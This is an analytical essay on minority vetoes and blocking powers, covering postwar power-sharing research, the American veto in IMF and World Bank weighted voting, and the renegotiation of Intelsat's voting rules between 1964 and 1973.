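Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) found in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* that guaranteed shares of power are common in states that have recently had a conflict, while institutions that limit rulers, such as independent courts, are comparatively rare there. Simple comparisons between countries are therefore likely to make vetoes and quotas look worse than they are, and courts look better.

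Attempts to deal with the problem have not settled the argument. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds that sharing power in the central cabinet works much better than its reputation suggests and is, on average, a suitable way to secure peace in multiethnic states. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”*, found that the outcome of a war affects whether a country adopts power-sharing, and that power-sharing then does not prevent new fighting. The first paper examines cabinets and the second examines rules such as proportional representation and autonomy, so both results could be right.

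### Inclusion, dispersion and constraint

Graham, Miller and Strøm studied the survival of democracy instead of peace. They combined data on 19 institutions into three indices and estimated whether a country's scores predicted that it would still be a democracy five years later. Their analysis covered all democracies from 1975 to 2015 and controlled for income, growth, ethnic diversity, past breakdowns and other factors. The five-year gap reduces the risk of blaming a reform for the crisis that prompted it.

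| Index | What it includes | All democracies | Within ten years of a civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Reserved posts, grand coalitions, minority vetoes | No clear effect | Chance of survival up 8.3% |
| Dispersive | Federalism, regional self-government | No clear effect | Down 19.7% |
| Constraining | Independent courts, civilian control of the army, religious freedom | Clear positive effect | Up 20.9% |

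The postwar figures compare a country at the 10th percentile of each index with one at the 90th. Across all democracies, an increase of one standard deviation in constraint raises the chance of surviving five years from 95.1% to 97.5%, which about halves the risk of breakdown.

Courts and civil liberties are more common in calm countries, so this result needs more checking than the others. Graham and colleagues repeated the test on ten groups of democracies in difficult conditions, including poor countries, new democracies and countries with a history of ethnic war, and found that constraint helped in all ten. Independent courts may still exist partly because a country's leaders already accept limits, but the finding is hard to dismiss as a side effect of peace and wealth.

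The result for inclusive institutions is weaker evidence about vetoes because it groups them with quotas and coalitions, relies heavily on what constitutions prescribe, and comes from only 31 postwar periods of democracy. Inclusion protected countries against elected leaders who seized extra powers, which is close to what a minority veto is for, but it did not protect them against military coups or renewed war.

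In one check, inclusive institutions reduced the survival of democracies that had no current or recent civil war. That is an argument for guarantees that expire or loosen, like South Africa's five years of shared government. But the researchers chose the ten-year limit for "recent" wars for convenience, and they got similar results with limits from five to 15 years. The finding is also an average across countries, so it would offer little reassurance to a minority that is still afraid after ten years.

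### Counting vetoes separately

Yılmaz's *Breaking the Cycle of “Civil” Violence* (2007) came closer to isolating vetoes. It covers 144 cases since 1945 in which a civil war ended or the parties signed a political settlement. Peace had failed in 77 of them by the end of 2004. Unlike most earlier work, the study includes agreements that collapsed at once.

Each additional veto point, meaning an actor whose consent a government needs, raised the risk of failure at any given time by 16%. By that estimate, the risk is about 56% higher in a country with four veto points than in a country with one. The result is shaky. It passes only a lenient statistical test, which would detect an effect one time in ten even if none existed. Leaving out agreements that never stopped the fighting raises the estimate to 44%, while counting only a new civil war as failure lowers it to 12%, which is not statistically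 significant.

The count also covers much more than minority vetoes. Every party in a coalition is a veto point, and so is a legislative chamber the government does not control. A dictatorship usually has just one. For Bosnia, Yılmaz counts the three members of the presidency and the High Representative, who can override them.

Yılmaz's explanation is still plausible. A majority accepts extensive vetoes when it is losing soldiers and cannot expect to win more by fighting. Once the war is over, it wants to revise the deal, but the vetoes block every lawful way to do so. Makarios was in a similar position in 1963, although Cyprus's settlement followed a revolt against Britain rather than a civil war.

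Yılmaz also found that federalism or regional autonomy cut the initial risk of failure by about 60%, whereas Graham and colleagues found that dispersing power endangered postwar democracies. Yılmaz measures peace under all kinds of government since 1945, while Graham and colleagues measure democracy since 1975. Even so, the findings differ enough to be a good reason not to base a constitution on a single statistical study.

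More recent work by Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig, cited in *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, favours vetoes, showing that where the rules prescribe a mutual veto, the ethnic groups in government represent a considerably larger share of the population. Vetoes may help minorities get into government as well as protect them once they are there. The same caution applies, because countries that already include their minorities may be more willing to grant them a veto.

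### How long constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 national constitutions adopted since 1789 for their 2009 book *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. They estimated a constitution's life expectancy at 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer if many groups had helped write them, and if they were detailed and fairly easy to amend. When a country cannot amend its constitution, people who want change have more reason to replace the whole document.

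The effect of the formal amendment rule is less clear. Ginsburg and Melton reported in 2015 that how often a country had amended its previous constitution, their measure of its amendment habits, predicted amendments better than the difficulty of the procedure did. George Tsebelis replied in 2022 that difficult procedures do make significant amendments rarer in democracies. The selection problem also applies here, since drafters may choose rigid rules because they expect trouble.

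A constitution's survival is a poor measure of whether its guarantees to a minority have survived. Cyprus's 1960 constitution is still formally in force, more than six decades after the Turkish Cypriot vetoes stopped working. Belgium's constitution dates from 1831 and has lasted partly because politicians could amend it, and its language guarantees were added by amendment in 1970. But a clause that the majority can easily amend does not protect a minority from that majority. A rule that allows change with the protected group's consent combines flexibility and protection better than Cyprus's Article 182, which barred even changes that the Turkish Cypriots wanted.

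### Do vetoes reward ethnic politics?

Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, argues that a veto gives parties a reason to present more and more issues as threats to their community. In a 2014 essay that Haymond quotes, he warned that where minorities have robust guarantees, "immobilism is a strong possibility".

Horowitz would rather change how politicians win elections. Under his preferred system, the alternative vote, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, the last-placed candidate is eliminated and that candidate's ballots pass to the voters' next choices. In a mixed district where no community has a majority, candidates need second preferences from outside their own group, which encourages them to be moderate.

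Arend Lijphart, the political scientist who developed the theory of power-sharing with mutual vetoes, expected leaders to use them sparingly. He reasoned that a group feels safer when it knows it can block a dangerous law, and that its leaders fear retaliatory vetoes and want to avoid deadlock. He objected to Horowitz's alternative, vote-pooling, on the grounds that minorities want to choose their own representatives, while vote-pooling may only let them pick the more acceptable candidate from the majority.

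Belgium fits Lijphart's account well because each language group is a minority somewhere, and ministers on both sides lose their jobs if the coalition falls. Bosnia fits Horowitz's account because parties in Republika Srpska that want a weak central state have little to fear from deadlock. The restraint Lijphart expects depends on leaders needing the shared government to work, which a constitution cannot guarantee.

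Horowitz's remedy also has problems. Bogaards, in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*, notes that the alternative vote encourages moderation only in mixed districts, which are hard to draw where communities live apart. Votes from outside a group can also elect representatives the group did not choose, as Lebanese Christians and Bosnian Croats have complained. Horowitz once praised Lebanon's electoral system for encouraging cooperation between communities.

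Bogaards shows that several countries combine the two approaches, and describes a Swiss rule that does so. The canton of Bern reserves a seat in its government for the French-speaking Bernese Jura. A candidate's score is the geometric mean of two vote shares, one in the Jura and one in the whole canton. Someone with 60% in the Jura and 20% in the canton scores √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 35%. A rival with 10% in the Jura and 60% in the canton scores about 24% and loses, despite having three times the support across the canton. The rule makes it hard for the majority to impose its own choice, and also hard for a candidate with no support outside the Jura to win.

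### Written and unwritten vetoes

In an undergraduate thesis, *The Comparative Effect of Minority Vetoes on Shared Governance*, Abdel-Fattah (2010) proposed that the more formal a minority veto is, the harder it becomes for parties from different communities to cooperate. The thesis compares Bosnia, where the constitution spells out the vetoes, with Lebanon, where they are informally understood.

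The idea is plausible because a written right gives a party something definite to invoke, while an understanding may have to be renegotiated each time. But Bosnia and Lebanon differ in too many other ways for comparing them to test it. Bosnia has two powerful territories and a foreign official who can impose laws. Lebanon has neither, but it has an armed party and was under Syrian domination until 2005. Any of these differences could affect cooperation as much as the wording of a veto.

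The contrast in formality is also weaker than it looks. Lebanon's constitution gives no named community a veto, but it does contain the two-thirds and one-third rules behind the blocking third. It is also not clear that cooperation has been better in Lebanon, which has twice gone more than two years without a president. Belgium also counts against the claim, because its vetoes are as formal as any and its language groups rarely invoke the alarm bell. Two cases are too few to establish Abdel-Fattah's general claim, though they can suggest a mechanism worth testing on a larger sample.

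### A fixed list, open vetoes or shared reasons

Most scholars who accept vetoes want to limit their abuse, but they disagree about how. Joanne McEvoy favours a list of vital interests fixed in the constitution. Everybody then knows in advance which laws need the minority's consent. Haymond explains that in Kosovo the protection for listed subjects applies without anyone having to invoke it.

Negotiators have an incentive to make such a list as long as possible, and may still leave out something that turns out to be vital. Adding it later means reopening the settlement. A group can also use its veto over a listed subject to bargain over an unlisted one. Turkish Cypriot members had a clear right to block taxes in 1961, and used it partly to get civil service jobs.

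Allison McCulloch would let communities define their own vital interests, because these change over time, but would require them to justify each veto. The risk is that parties will call everything vital and treat the justification as a formality. Northern Ireland has a version of this arrangement, with a statement of grounds and a 14-day wait, but it did not stop the DUP from blocking the Irish-medium education bill in November 2026.

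*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes a stricter test. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people should defend important laws with reasons that others can share as free and equal citizens. A community could still decide what was vital to it, but it would also have to show, in terms fair to everyone affected, why the proposal should not pass. If an independent body found the reasons inadequate, the ordinary majority would decide. Human rights law would supply much of the shared standard, since communities cannot rewrite it to suit themselves.

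The article tests this on an invented bill that would let local councils allocate public housing. A community that remembers discrimination by those councils wants to block the bill. International law protects the right to adequate housing but does not specify which level of government should provide the housing, so the veto would fail. If the councils later discriminated, that would be a separate violation.

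*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* accepts this outcome, but the outcome exposes a serious weakness in the proposal. The community wants a veto because it does not trust what the councils will do once they have power. A test limited to whether the bill itself is compatible with human rights does not address this commitment problem, and it offers a remedy after the harm has happened. The test would work better if past discrimination counted as a reason that others should accept.

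Somebody also has to judge the reasons. A constitutional court has the authority, but its rulings on vital interests can make it look partisan. Bosnia's court has three foreign judges alongside two from each main people, and Bosnian Serb politicians have said they will fill the empty Serb seats only if the foreign judges are removed. The article therefore leans towards equality or human rights commissions, whose independence might make their opinions hard to disregard. But commissions usually only advise, so a determined party could ignore them. If their decisions became binding, the communities would have the same reason to fight over who sat on them as they have with a court.

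## The IMF and World Bank: weighted votes and the American blocking minority

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends for development. Both date from the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, and both give members votes roughly in proportion to the money they put in. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes in each, which makes it the only member able to block the most important decisions on its own. This veto protected the strongest member against relative decline, unlike the vetoes in Cyprus and Bosnia, which protected groups that feared a stronger neighbour.

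### How money becomes votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which sets how much money it must provide. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset whose value depends on five major currencies. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Under the amendment that the Parliament of Australia reproduces, basic votes make up 5.502% of the total, or 1,452 per member with 191 members and about 5.04 million votes in all.

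| | Quota (SDR million) | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82,994.2 | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Ethiopia | 300.7 | 3,007 | 1,452 | 4,459 | 0.09% |

Basic votes are nearly a third of Ethiopia's total and a tiny fraction of America's. Each member used to get a fixed 250. As quotas grew, basic votes shrank from about 11% of all votes to about 2%, and *The Governance* (2024) partly attributes the imbalance between industrial and developing countries to this decline. Since 2011 the rule has fixed basic votes' share of the total instead of their number, so the share no longer falls as quotas grow.

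The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, works similarly. Each share carries one vote, and basic votes make up 5.55% of the total. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) lists the IMF's votes, and the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists the Bank's as of 16 April 2026.

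| | IMF | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 15.98% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 6.88% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.75% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.09% |
| France | 4.03% | 3.75% |
| United Kingdom | 4.03% | 3.75% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.95% |

If every IMF member except the United States supports a proposal, it receives 83.51% of the votes and fails where the rules require 85%. At the World Bank, the other members together hold 84.02%.

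Decisions that need an 85% majority include changing quotas, creating new SDRs, selling gold, expelling a member and amending the Articles of Agreement, the treaty that serves as the Fund's constitution (IMF 2016). Some others, such as setting interest rates on loans, need 70%. Ordinary decisions, including whether to lend to a particular country, need only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States cannot veto a loan. The Fund's executive board usually decides by consensus rather than by voting, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020), though its members know the vote shares.

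### Why the threshold is 85%

The original IMF Articles, in the text on GovInfo, required four fifths of the votes for any change in quotas and for amendments. The United States then held roughly a third of the votes, more than enough to block either.

| Change | Old rule | New rule | American share at the time | Could the US have blocked under the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 1969: quota changes after a general review | 80% | 85% | About 22% | Yes |
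| IMF, 1978: all quota changes, and amendments | 80% | 85% | Just under 20% | No |
| World Bank, 1989: amendments | 80% | 85% | Below 20% | No |

The fall in the American share explains why the threshold rose in 1978 and 1989 but not why it rose in 1969, though it is usually given as the reason for all three changes. The first amendment, which New Zealand copied into its *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* (1968), kept the four-fifths rule for quota changes outside a general review, and the United States could have blocked a change at either 80% or 85%. The 85% rule mattered to the six countries of the European Economic Community. Together they held about 16% of the votes, and they wanted a joint veto in return for accepting the SDR, which the same amendment created.

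By the mid-1970s the American share of the vote was close to the 20% needed to block under the old rule, and a quota review negotiated alongside the second amendment would leave it just short. The second amendment, which took effect on 1 April 1978, raised the majority required for amendments and all quota changes to 85%. The World Bank made the same change to its amendment rule in 1989, after an increase in Japan's share had reduced the American share.

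The United States could not impose the higher threshold, because an amendment needed four fifths of the votes and the consent of many other countries. But while it still had a veto under the old rule, it could block any review that would take that veto away. A few years later it might no longer have had a veto to use. A declining party does best to ask for entrenchment early. The United States had more to bargain with than South Africa's National Party did, because the other members still wanted its money.

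At the IMF, the United States can block any attempt to remove its veto. Other members could push the American share below 15% only by changing quotas, or lower the 85% threshold only by amending the Articles, and both need 85% of the vote. The American veto at the World Bank is less secure because the Bank can issue new shares with a three-quarters majority, which the United States cannot block. The United States is entitled to buy its proportion of them, but Congress has to provide the money. The Congressional Research Service (2024) put the American share at 15.49% in May 2024, about half a percentage point from losing the veto. The share has since recovered, probably because countries pay for new shares at different times.

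### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the result. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal and marks each member whose votes the combination needs to pass. A member's index is its share of all the marks.

Suppose three members, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51.

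| Winning combination | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each. Their power is therefore 60%, 20% and 20%. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because each can win only with A.

Petróczy calculated the index for all members of the IMF's Board of Governors, its highest body, at every threshold from 50% to 87%. These are some of the results.

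| | United States | China | Germany | Brazil | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.22% | 0.09% |
| Power at 50% | 23.26% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.05% | 0.08% |
| Power at 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.58% | 0.15% |

On ordinary decisions, the United States has a considerably larger share of voting power than of votes, while nearly every other member has a smaller one. On decisions that require an 85% majority, it seems to have no more power than Germany, which is odd because Germany, unlike the United States, cannot block a decision alone.

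This is because the Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely. Very few random combinations reach 85%, and most of those that do only barely reach it, so they would fail without Germany's 5% just as they would without America's 16%. Real IMF votes are very different. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved an increase in quotas (IMF, 2023). Without Germany's support the proposal would still have had more than 87%, but without American support it would have had about 76% and failed. When nearly everyone agrees, only a member that can block alone has an effective veto, and the index does not capture this.

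The index is more useful for comparing thresholds on contested questions. Petróczy finds that power matches votes most closely at 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power, and no member's power would differ from its votes by more than about 3%. However, decisions would be harder to reach than under simple majority, because only 26% of all possible combinations of members can pass a proposal at 58%, compared with about half at 50%.

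The paper suggests that thresholds are generally easier to change than voting weights, which countries tie to economic size or old agreements. That may hold for a new organisation, but the IMF's Articles of Agreement set its special majorities. Lowering the 85% threshold to 58% would therefore require 85% of the vote, so the United States would have to agree to give up its veto.

### Can smaller members block too?

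Any group with more than 15% of the votes can block the same decisions as the United States. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium together have 15.42%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have just over 14%, slightly too little to block a decision, but with the five countries that joined their BRICS group in 2024 and 2025 they have nearly 17%.

These blocs are fragile. If Belgium alone left the European group, the other four would have 14.12% and no veto. A proposal's supporters would therefore only have to satisfy Belgium, as its partners know. India and China disagree about many things, including how much influence China should have. The United States doesn't need a coalition with other countries, although it does need Congress to agree.

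Truly small countries are much further from 15%. The Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* reports that Ethiopia shares a seat on the executive board with 16 other African countries, and that together they hold 1.40% of the votes, less than a tenth of what they would need to block a decision. By Petróczy's figures, the 92 smallest members, almost half of the membership, hold less than 7% between them. They can help a larger country block a decision, but that country will have its own reasons for wanting to block it.

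Small countries do have one real protection, which is that an amendment to the Articles needs three fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes. Three fifths is 115 of the 191 members, so any 77 can block an amendment, and the 77 smallest have under 6% of the votes. Since the Articles fix the share of basic votes, small countries can prevent anyone from taking those votes away. The three-fifths rule does not apply to quota changes or loans, though. Poor countries mostly complain about the conditions the Fund attaches to its loans, and a bloc with 15% of the votes cannot veto those.

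Poor countries also want more votes, which a power to block does not help them get. David Rapkin and Jonathan Strand, whose work Petróczy cites, have argued for a double majority, in which a proposal would need most of the votes and the support of most members. That would give small countries a say in everyday decisions, but adopting it would require an amendment, which needs American consent.

### The quota reform of 2010

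In December 2010 the Board of Governors approved a reform that doubled quotas, from SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion. It moved more than six percentage points of quota share towards emerging economies and put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members. A linked amendment required every member of the executive board to be elected. Members hoped to complete the reform by October 2012, but the amendment did not take effect until 26 January 2016.

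The American government had helped negotiate the reform and supported it, and the United States would have kept its veto. But under American law a change to the Articles needs approval from Congress, so Congress holds the veto in practice, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* points out. Many Republicans objected to the cost or to the Fund's lending in Europe. By 2014 more than 140 countries with about 77% of the votes had accepted the amendment, but they could not bring it into force without the United States. Congress approved it in December 2015, in a spending law that let the United States raise its quota by SDR 40,871.8 million.

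The other members found ways around part of the delay. In 2012 many of them promised the IMF more than $400 billion in loans, without a US contribution. This gave the IMF money without giving emerging economies more votes. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016 without the United States. China would probably have wanted such a bank anyway, but the stalled reform made it easier to persuade others to join.

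Much the same has happened with the quota increase that governors approved in 2023. It raises every quota by 50%, so it barely changes anyone's share of the votes. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not. It holds about 17.4% of quotas, so without its consent the total cannot rise above about 82.6%, short of the required 85%. In May 2026 the board extended the deadline for consents to 15 November (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in October that the government was still seeking Congress's approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). Meanwhile the Fund has kept its lending capacity mostly intact by extending its loans from individual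 members.

### Is the veto the price of American membership?

Defenders of the 85% rule say that without it the largest contributor might pay less or leave. Congress has been reluctant to fund institutions it cannot control, and delaying a reform does less damage than losing a sixth of the Fund's quotas. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO), where every country has one vote, in January 2026, but remains in the IMF and the Bank, although Bessent has criticised both for straying from their core work. This comparison is weak evidence at best for the defenders' argument, because Washington's quarrel with the WHO was mainly about the pandemic and money.

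The financial part of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Since 1944 the Articles have required a member's consent to any change in its quota, so the United States would not need a veto to avoid paying more. The veto lets it stop other countries from paying more and gaining votes, which protects its rank. It also has some financial use, such as preventing the sale of the Fund's gold, but a narrower veto could cover that.

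It is hard to know how much the United States would mind losing the veto. It would still have by far the most votes, both headquarters in Washington and, by custom, the choice of the Bank's president. At Intelsat it accepted the loss of an outright majority and stayed. Still, the other members would take a considerable risk by removing the veto, and under the present rules they cannot remove it unless the United States agrees.

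China's small share of the votes strains this arrangement more than the delays do. China produces about a sixth of the world's output but has only 6.08% of the IMF's votes. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role. They expect many countries to regard the next quota review, due in 2028, as illegitimate if it leaves the formula and the vote shares unchanged. Bessent also wants a new formula that reflects members' relative positions in the world economy. If it gave more weight to output, both the United States and China would probably gain, and the Europeans would have to decide whether to use their 15% to block it.

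## Intelsat: a dominant state that agreed to lose its majority

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001. The United States began with 61% of the votes and promised to renegotiate within a few years. In 1973 it accepted a limit of 40% and lost the power to block decisions alone. At the IMF, by contrast, the United States kept its veto by getting the voting threshold raised as its share of the votes fell.

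### Why the United States wanted partners

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President John F. Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global satellite network. The United States was behind in the race but well ahead in communications satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes copying Intelsat for advanced AI. A network that reached Africa, Asia and Latin America would also bring the United States influence there. The telephone company AT&T planned satellites that needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.

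The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* made it US policy to build the satellite system with other countries. It created COMSAT, a private company with some government-appointed directors, to carry out this policy. Several senators had filibustered the bill, arguing that the United States should own the satellites and lease circuits to everyone else.

The United States could build the satellites alone, but it needed other governments' cooperation to create a working network. COMSAT had the money and technology to build satellites, and it ordered the first one before any partner signed. But a call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments decided who could build one on their territory. Each also had a vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies.

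European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc, and the United States brought in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in return for a promise of new ones later.

### Who could block what from 1964

Each member's quota set both its share of the costs and its votes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the United States 61%, western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together 8.5%. New members would reduce these quotas proportionally, but could hold no more than 17% in total. The American share could thus fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a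 minimum of 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent, because 83% of 60.1% is just under 50%.

The governing committee took routine decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could carry them alone once enough members attended. Fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, needed more. On these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. At the start the United States held 61 votes and the other members 39, so a proposal needed 73.5 votes to pass. It could not pass without the United States, which needed at least 12.5 votes from other members.

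If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for decisions on satellite types, budgets, contracts and launches. The lower margin applied only to the first two phases of the programme, which were due to achieve basic global coverage in 1967.

| Members opposing a proposal that the United States supported | Other votes available | Needing 12.5 | Needing 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
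| Britain, France and West Germany | 18.4 | Passes | Passes |
| All of western Europe | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Western Europe and Japan | 6.5 | Fails | Fails |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 30.5 | Passes | Passes |

A united Europe could delay the first satellites for two months but could not stop them if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States. Those three countries had a combined quota of exactly 8.5%, presumably by design. If Japan, with 2%, joined the Europeans instead, together they could veto the satellites. On later satellites, and on subjects such as charges, Europe could block a proposal indefinitely without Japan's help.

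This European veto would weaken as Intelsat grew, because newcomers' votes also counted towards the 12.5 points. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of all votes, they, Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply those points without any European votes. The Europeans therefore had good reason to want the renegotiation soon.

The protection small countries had was mostly a right to be heard. A member needed a quota of at least 1.5% for its own seat on the committee, and only eight of America's 18 original partners qualified. The others had to form groups to be represented. Forethought finds that in practice the committee took most decisions unanimously.

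### A promise that was easy to evade

Article IX of the 1964 agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. The parties were to aim for a new agreement by 1970. The new agreement had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help set general policy, but Article IX did not specify how many votes each party would have.

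Article XV kept the old terms in force until new ones replaced them, whereas a sunset clause would have ended them on a set date. Failure to agree would therefore have preserved the American majority. The United States could have held the conference, rejected every proposal and still complied with the letter of the agreement.

In October 1967, the United States first proposed limiting any country to half of the votes and requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions. This would have ended its outright majority but kept its veto as long as it held more than a third of the votes. The Europeans replied that no two or three of the largest members should be able to impose or prevent a decision.

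Before the conference, State Department officials concluded that they could not get a permanent veto. Doyle and Miller (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, recommended trading it for something of similar value, such as several more years of COMSAT managing the system. Rather than a cut in American votes, they preferred a rule that no two members could block a decision, because the United States could almost certainly find two or more allies on anything important.

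Elliot Richardson opened the conference in Washington on 24 February 1969 (*Welcoming Remarks*, 1969). The talks took 27 months. Australia and Japan, two of the three countries that had held the balance under the 60-day rule, proposed the main compromise in 1970. The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973.

### The rules after 1973

The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) based votes on the new Board of Governors on each member's use of the network, mainly for international traffic. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total. The other governors shared any excess equally, so a small member gained as many votes from the cap as a large one.

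A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it;
- all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had.

Suppose the board has 24 governors and the United States casts 40% of the votes.

| Governors against | Votes in favour | Governors in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 60% | 23 | Passes by the second route |
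| The United States and two others with 10% | 50% | 21 | Passes by the second route |
| The United States and three others with 11% | 49% | 20 | Fails |
| Four others with 20% | 80% | 20 | Passes by the first route |
| Four others with 35% | 65% | 20 | Fails |

The United States now needed three allies to block a decision, but they could be of any size. This was close to what Doyle and Miller had wanted, but required one more ally. It also met the European demand, since no three members could impose or block a decision.

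The United States also could not block an amendment to the agreement on its own. An amendment first needed two thirds of the votes in the Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote. It then had to be ratified either by two thirds of the member states, if they also held two thirds of the investment, or by 85% of the states regardless of investment. With the 79 members of 1971, the United States would have needed 11 other states to join it in stopping an amendment that had passed the Assembly.

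Small members also gained more say. Groups of at least five from one region could have a governor on the Board however little they had invested, up to a limit of five such seats. Under Article VIII, each government or telephone company that had invested had one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought describes the voting there as weighted. But the Board ran the network, and the Assembly was mostly limited to making recommendations to it.

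COMSAT got a six-year management contract, which ended in February 1979. A director general answerable to the Board was to take charge by the end of 1976. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation later in the talks, recalled in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the director general then had to contract out as much of the operating work as practicable to COMSAT. Article XI requires contracting out, but it allows the work to go to any competent body, not just COMSAT.

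### Regional systems and American rockets

The United States had wanted a single global system, but Europe wanted the right to its own satellites. Article XIV allowed separate international systems after consultation about technical interference and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The negotiators argued at length about sanctions and agreed on none, so the Assembly's findings were only recommendations.

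But Europe did not yet have a rocket that could launch such satellites. American policy, which the White House updated in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967), allowed the government to refuse satellite technology for uses that conflicted with the single global system. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson told COMSAT, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that the United States would promise launches for a European regional system only if two thirds of the Assembly approved the system. He thought there was only the remotest chance of such a majority if the United States was opposed.

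An Assembly recommendation was therefore close to binding on anyone who needed an American rocket. The United States launched the Franco-German Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975 on condition that their owners did not use them commercially. American control over launches lost most of its force after Europe's own Ariane rocket first flew in December 1979. For most of the 1970s, the United States had more influence over rival systems than its votes in Intelsat alone gave it.

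### Why the leading state kept its promise

The United States expected to become weaker at Intelsat, whereas the side making the promise in the worked example of the declining party was about to become stronger. Europe was developing its own satellites, which made the American promise easier to enforce each year. The United States also had less to give up by keeping it as time went on. Washburn told Seavey that COMSAT expected other countries' use of the network to grow faster than America's, which would have reduced the American share even without a cap.

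This explains why a concession was likely eventually, but not why the United States made one while the old terms still gave it a majority. The main reason was probably that it needed the other members' cooperation. Intelsat had 69 members by 1969, and the network was useful to American callers only if the countries they called stayed in it. Members could leave on three months' notice. A small country that left would mainly have hurt itself, but a European withdrawal would have damaged the busiest routes and weakened the case for a single system.

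Cold War aims gave the United States another reason not to rely on the default. State Department papers for the conference list several American objectives, including avoiding the impression that Intelsat was an exclusive club under American domination. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small, but an obvious American refusal to renegotiate would have helped it recruit. Still, Cold War aims alone don't explain the terms, because the United States bargained for more than two years and treated the veto as something to trade.

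The concession was much safer because the military stakes in a telephone network were low. Article XIV exempted satellites used solely for national security, and the armed forces had their own systems for sensitive messages. They planned to use the civilian network for unclassified traffic, so it had some military value. Rockets had the most obvious military use, because a satellite launcher could also carry a nuclear warhead. The 1964 agreement gave members free use of inventions from Intelsat's satellite contracts but excluded information about launchers, which the United States kept to itself.

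Washburn's account probably makes the process sound more harmonious than it was, since he had negotiated the agreement and was speaking to COMSAT's own history project. Even so, he remembered that COMSAT's chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

### Competition and privatisation

The United States had resisted the weak rule on separate systems but later benefited from it. In 1985 its communications regulator approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Washburn objected that if the United States went ahead after an adverse finding, it would be "thumbing its nose" at nearly every other member, but he accepted that Intelsat could not punish it. He expected fibre-optic cables to threaten Intelsat more than private satellites would, and in the 1990s cables took most of its point-to-point telephone traffic.

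Competition also undermined the bargain between rich and poor members. Article V required Intelsat to charge all users the same rate for the same service. When rivals forced prices down on busy routes, poor countries with no alternative got the lower price too. Forethought argues that rich countries then stopped supporting the arrangement, and that the end of the Cold War removed America's political reason for keeping it. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised.

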